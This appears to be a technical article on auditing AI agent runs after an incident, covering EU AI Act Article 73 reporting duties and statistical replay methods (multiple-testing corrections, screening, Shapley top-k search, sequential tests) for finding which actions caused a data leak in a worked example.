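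Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting an incident. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any event, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a human decision between the system's output and the harm does not necessarily break the link.

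Article 73 requires a link between the whole system and the harm. In the storage run, the provider could probably establish this link from the log entry for the copy command, without computing Shapley values or identifying a decisive step. If its analysis isn't finished by the deadline, the provider may file an incomplete report and add to it later. After reporting, it must carry out an investigation, which includes finding the responsible actions. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider of an agent therefore has good reason to preserve the exact model version, tools and snapshots needed for a replay.

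Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty to report in Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. An agent that moves files between storage services may not count as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules, so this would in practice delay the duty to report as well.

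## Dividing a fixed budget between screening and confirmation

An auditor working to a deadline cannot replay every action often enough to test it. A two-stage audit first picks a list of candidates using a screening method that needs few or no replays, such as log reading or a group search. The auditor then tests only those candidates by replay. The length of the list and the number of continuations per candidate determine how much computation the audit needs and what it can miss.

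### How many continuations the tests take

Suppose the auditor of the storage run wants to find every action that changed the chance of a leak by at least 0.3. Each test has two arms: continuations that keep the original action and continuations that replace it. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 2,000 harmless actions would produce about 100 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. With $m$ tests, each arm then needs

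$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.05/2m}+z_{0.2})^2}{\delta^2}$$

continuations, where $\delta=0.3$ is the effect to be found, $\sigma^2=1/4$ is the largest variance that a 0-or-1 outcome can have, and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The term $z_{0.2}=0.84$ gives each test a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. For 2,000 tests the other term is 4.21, and for 40 tests it is 3.23.

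| Actions tested | Continuations per arm | Continuations in total | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 1,480 | 1.5 million |
| 40 | 92 | 7,360 | 7.4 million |
| 200 | 113 | 45,200 | 45 million |
| 2,000 | 143 | 572,000 | 572 million |

The figures assume independent continuations, two-sided tests, separate arms for every action and candidates spread evenly over the run. Most of the saving comes from running fewer tests, since the milder correction makes each test only about a third smaller.

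The formula overestimates the number of continuations needed when harm is very rare or very common, because such outcomes vary less. For example, redrawing action 310 lowers the leak rate from 20% to 1%, a change of only 0.19, but 92 continuations per arm would detect it nearly 90% of the time.

An auditor who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged actions that are harmless. This lets the auditor flag more actions using the same continuations, which suits a safety audit.

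### A cause that the screen drops

The auditor never tests an action that the screen leaves out, so the chance of finding a cause is the screen's recall multiplied by the test's power. With a recall of 90% and a power of 80%, that chance is 72%. If finding each of the three causes of the storage leak were independent of finding the others, the audit would find all three 37% of the time, compared with 51% if it tested every action with the same power.

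More continuations cannot recover causes that the screen misses. Raising the power to 99% takes 172 continuations per arm, or about 13,800 in total for 40 candidates, but the chance of finding a cause still cannot exceed 90%. If the screen is a log reader that identifies the right step in 24% of runs, as the best method on LongRCA Bench did, even a perfect confirmation test would find only 24% of the causes.

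A longer list helps, and 200 candidates still take less than a tenth of the continuations needed for all 2,000 actions. Combining different screens may help more. Geneticists face the same problem when they choose which of many DNA markers to examine in a second sample. In simulations in *A powerful hybrid approach to select top single-nucleotide polymorphisms*, ranking markers by p-value and keeping the top 10 selected one true marker 52.2% of the time. Keeping the top 20 raised this only to 57.9%. Filling half of the 20 places from a ranking by effect size raised it to 89.9%, while selection of a second true marker fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. An auditor could fill half the list from a log reader and half from a group search, because the two tend to miss different causes.

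### Why the tests need fresh continuations

Suppose the auditor screens 2,000 harmless actions by replay, using 16 continuations per arm for each action, and the leak rate is 20% in both arms. The 40 actions with the largest apparent increases in leak rate would show an average increase of about 0.34, which is more than the effect the auditor is looking for. On fresh continuations, their average increase would be close to zero. These actions ranked highest because their random errors were large, and testing them on the same data would include those errors again.

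Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping", and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists it. If the auditor picks the 40 most extreme results from 2,000 harmless actions and tests them on the same continuations, correcting for 40 tests does not fix the problem. The correction requires a p-value below 0.00125, but about 2.5 of the 2,000 actions will reach that level by chance, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92% instead of 5%.

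Reusing data is sometimes valid. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against a blanket ban and quotes a narrower condition, that reuse is a problem when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion even if there is no effect. A log reader's choice of candidates does not depend on the random draws in later replays, so the auditor has to correct only for the candidates. *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (2010) found that a filter of this kind increased discoveries in one genetic dataset by 50%, but warns that some published filters break the error guarantee. In an example from *Filtering, FDR and power*, researchers filtered genes by the size of their change and aimed for a false discovery rate of 5%, but laboratory checks put it at 11–20%.

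If the screen used replays, the auditor can pool those continuations with the ones from confirmation by correcting for every action screened. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes this approach for 3,205 genes, pooling both stages for the genes that passed the screen but correcting for all 3,205. Pooling can be worth the stricter correction. In simulations with 10 markers, *Robust Association Tests for the Replication of Genome-Wide Association Studies* found that it raised power by up to 15.9% over testing the second stage alone.

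### Replaying some of the rejected actions

To estimate how much the screen missed, the auditor can also test a random sample of the actions it rejected. If the auditor tests 100 of the 1,960 rejected actions, each is selected with probability 0.051. *Inverse-probability weighting* therefore counts each cause found in this sample as $1/0.051\approx 20$ causes. The weighted count is an unbiased estimate of how many rejected actions would have passed the test. The auditor can also sample more heavily from actions that narrowly missed the list, in which case a cause drawn with probability ½ counts as two.

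Testing 100 of the rejected actions measures the screen's failure rate but is a poor way to find missed causes, because the sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular one. Even if none of the 100 tests finds a cause, up to about 70 could remain among the rejected actions, at 95% confidence and assuming the tests have 80% power. The sample also brings the number of tests to 140 and the total to about 30,500 continuations, four times as many as for the 40 candidates alone.

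### Calibrated counterfactual replay

Meng and colleagues use the same weighting to give every action a score. A small neural network predicts the effect $d$ of each action. The method then replays the action with a known probability $q$ and calculates

$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the method replayed the action and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the difference in outcome between one continuation with the original action and one with an alternative. An action without a replay keeps its predicted score. As with a corrected surrogate, poor predictions do not bias the estimate, provided the method fixes the predictor before the replays begin.

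To decide where to replay, the network also predicts each action's cost $c$ and the expected square of the residual $D-d$, which is the prediction error. Meng and colleagues multiply the expected squared residual by the action's influence on the training update to get a weight $w$, and set

$$q=\sqrt{\frac{w}{\eta c}}$$

but never below a floor (0.05 by default) or above 1. They choose $\eta$ so that the expected cost equals the budget. Quadrupling the expected squared residual doubles an action's chance of a replay, and quadrupling its cost halves it. An auditor who is not training an agent can leave out the influence on training.

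They tested the scores on 2,000 decision points in an artificial environment where they could calculate every effect exactly. The typical error was 0.116 for the predictions alone, 0.067 with this allocation and 0.065 when every action had the same chance of a replay. Their allocation reduced the error in the training update by 7%, which is what they designed it to do, but an auditor who wants accurate scores for single actions would do slightly better with equal chances. These errors are much smaller than an auditor could expect, because each score was averaged over 256 separate rounds of replay.

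An agent trained with the scores answered 56.7% of questions correctly with complete evidence on one question set and 36.8% on another. That was 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points more than with a method that had the same access to replays but lacked the weighted correction. After a single training update from identical replay data, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit came from many updates, over which the noise in individual scores could average out.

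An audit of one run does not have that advantage. Suppose the predicted effect is 0.05, the selection probability is 0.05 and the replay shows a difference of 1. The score is then $0.05+20\times0.95=19.05$, although no action can change the outcome by more than 1. Meng and colleagues found that the correction raised the variance of the scores from 0.027 to 1.9 across 16,000 decisions. One score in 1,000 exceeded 16.5 in absolute value, and the top 1% of decisions accounted for 26% of the total weight in the training update. In a stress test, 4 of 32 training runs became unstable. Raising the floor to 0.20 and doubling the budget cut the variance by more than half and eliminated the instability, but did not improve the agent's answers.

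Better predictions solve only part of this problem. The variance of a score is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{q}+\Bigl(\frac1q-1\Bigr)(d-\Delta)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the replay difference. A perfect predictor removes the second term and leaves the first. If harm occurs half the time in both arms and $q=0.05$, the standard deviation is still 3.2. An auditor might be tempted to limit the largest corrections by dividing by 0.10 instead of the true 0.05, but half of the prediction's error would then remain in the average score. For an audit, it is safer to use the weighted scores only for averages over many actions, and to judge each candidate on its own full set of continuations.

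The method can also overrun its budget. Its cost predictions were off by 17% on average, and replays used 2.4% more than planned at the default floor. Meng and colleagues let every selected replay finish because cancelling some after seeing partial results could bias the scores.

### Stopping early on unimportant actions

Giving every action the same number of continuations wastes most of them on actions that are clearly harmless or clearly important. Methods for *top-k identification* look only for the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) keeps a confidence interval for each player and repeatedly samples the two that are hardest to separate: the one in the current top $k$ with the lowest lower limit and the one outside it with the highest upper limit. Sampling stops when these limits overlap by no more than a small tolerance. On credit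 decisions with 11 to 61 input features and $k=4$, the paper's two methods needed 1.2 to 14.2 times fewer evaluations than sampling until every interval was narrow, though the largest problem still took about 28,000 evaluations.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, measure all players against the same random coalition, adding each player that is absent and removing each that is present. Two players' estimates then tend to be too high or too low together, so much of the error cancels when the method compares them. They found that the best method for estimating all the values was not always the best for finding the top $k$. Measuring $n$ players against one coalition takes $n+1$ evaluations, which is 2,001 for the whole storage run but only 41 for 40 candidates.

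The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the $k$-th value and the next. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which ranks passages of text by Shapley values computed from a surrogate, bounds the total error by the sampling error plus twice the surrogate's largest error. The ranking selects the correct top $k$ if this total stays below half the gap. In the noise-free storage run with $k=3$, the gap is 1/3. About 810 random orders are enough if the surrogate is exact, but if it can be wrong by 1/12 or more, the bound gives no guarantee no matter how many orders the auditor samples.

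An auditor also has to choose $k$ without knowing how many causes there are. With $k=2$, the method must leave out one of the three causes. With $k=5$, it must include two of the 1,997 actions whose value is zero. Testing whether each action's effect exceeds a threshold avoids this problem.

Early stopping needs its own correction. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) explain in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that sampling until a result becomes significant produces too many false alarms. For example, an auditor who tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the sample has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Goldwasser and Hooker use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which allows for repeated checks.

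For example, suppose the leak rate is known to be 50% with the original action, and the auditor wants to test whether a replacement lowers it to 20%. The test tracks the probability of the results at a 20% leak rate divided by their probability at 50%. Each continuation that leaks multiplies this ratio by $0.2/0.5=0.4$, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by $0.8/0.5=1.6$. For 40 tests, the auditor reports an effect if the ratio reaches 640 and drops the action if it falls to 0.2. An action with no effect on the leak rate takes about nine continuations on average, compared with 38 in a test of fixed size.

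With 2,000 tests, the upper limit rises to 32,000 but the lower limit stays at 0.2, so a harmless action still takes about nine continuations. The auditor could then test the whole run with about 18,000 continuations, without screening first. But this requires knowing the leak rate with the original action at every point, and the auditor needs more continuations if that rate has to be measured separately each time. The test would also miss about one in five causes with an effect of 0.3, and more of those with smaller effects.

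Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, explain that harmless items use up most of the budget because a method must sample each one at least as often as the most-sampled cause if it is to find every cause. Ignoring constants, their bounds for three causes among 2,000 actions imply that adaptive sampling needs about a seventh as many samples as equal sampling. They also show that no method can declare that it has found every cause, because an effect can always be too small to detect. It can only conclude that any cause it missed has an effect no larger than a stated size.

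### Testing pairs and larger sets

Testing candidates one at a time cannot find causes that are each enough to produce the outcome alone, such as the two leaks of the same password. The auditor should therefore start by replacing all 40 candidates at once, which is the same check TracLLM uses to look for further causes.

If the leak stops, the auditor can search the candidates for smaller sets. Forty candidates form 780 pairs, compared with 1,999,000 for the whole run. Detecting a change of 0.3 from replacing a pair takes 131 continuations per arm after correction, or about 204,000 in total. Pairs that begin at the same action can share the continuations that keep the original actions, which lowers the total to about 107,000. Measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of replacing a pair takes four times as many continuations, because it compares four coalitions instead of two.

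Testing groups before pairs usually takes far fewer continuations. *stageR* does this in genetics by testing a gene as a whole, then testing its transcripts separately only if the gene passes. An auditor could replace all the candidate actions that handled a password and, if that prevents the leak, test each one alone. In the password example, the group would pass but neither action would pass alone, so the auditor would then test the pair. Like a group search, this shortcut can miss causes that cancel each other out.

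All of these tests depend on the original list, and a screen that removes one action at a time would probably have dropped both password leaks.

### What an audit report should state

The auditor should report how many actions the screen rejected, the criteria it used to reject them, and the results of a random check of the rejected actions. An auditor who replayed only 40 of 2,000 actions cannot validly conclude that no other action contributed.

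The auditor should list separately the actions that could not be tested, for instance because nobody could restore an outside service. Logs cannot replace these tests. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that without restored states or further assumptions, even the direction of an effect can be impossible to determine. Suppose an agent sends a file only when a hidden setting is on, and every run leaks records. Not sending the file might have prevented the leak when the setting was on, which would mean that sending it raises the risk. Or sending the file might have prevented the leak when the setting was off, which would mean that sending it lowers the risk. The logs would be identical in both cases.

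Zhang's survey proposes a standard card for such claims, which includes the unit tested, the replacement and the supporting evidence. The report should also describe how closely the restored states matched the originals. For example, Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations for one set of questions, which puts the mismatch rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence for the fields they checked.

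Each tested action needs an estimate and an interval that allows for the number of tests. With 92 continuations per arm and measured rates equal to the assumed ones, the redraw results for the storage run would be:

| Action | Leak rate, kept | Leak rate, redrawn | Effect (interval corrected for 40 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310, public folder | 20% | 1% | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
| 1,212, transfer plan | 97% | 20% | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.92) |
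| 1,940, copy | 100% | 97% | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The interval for the copy includes zero, so the report should say that redrawing it changed the leak rate by at most about 0.09. It should not call the copy harmless, because the agent usually copies the files again after a redraw.

The report should give the smallest effect that the tests could reliably have found. For 40 candidates with 92 continuations per arm, this is a change of 0.3 in the probability of a leak, at 80% power. With 16 continuations per arm, it is about 0.72, so the tests would probably have missed an action that raised the probability by 0.5.
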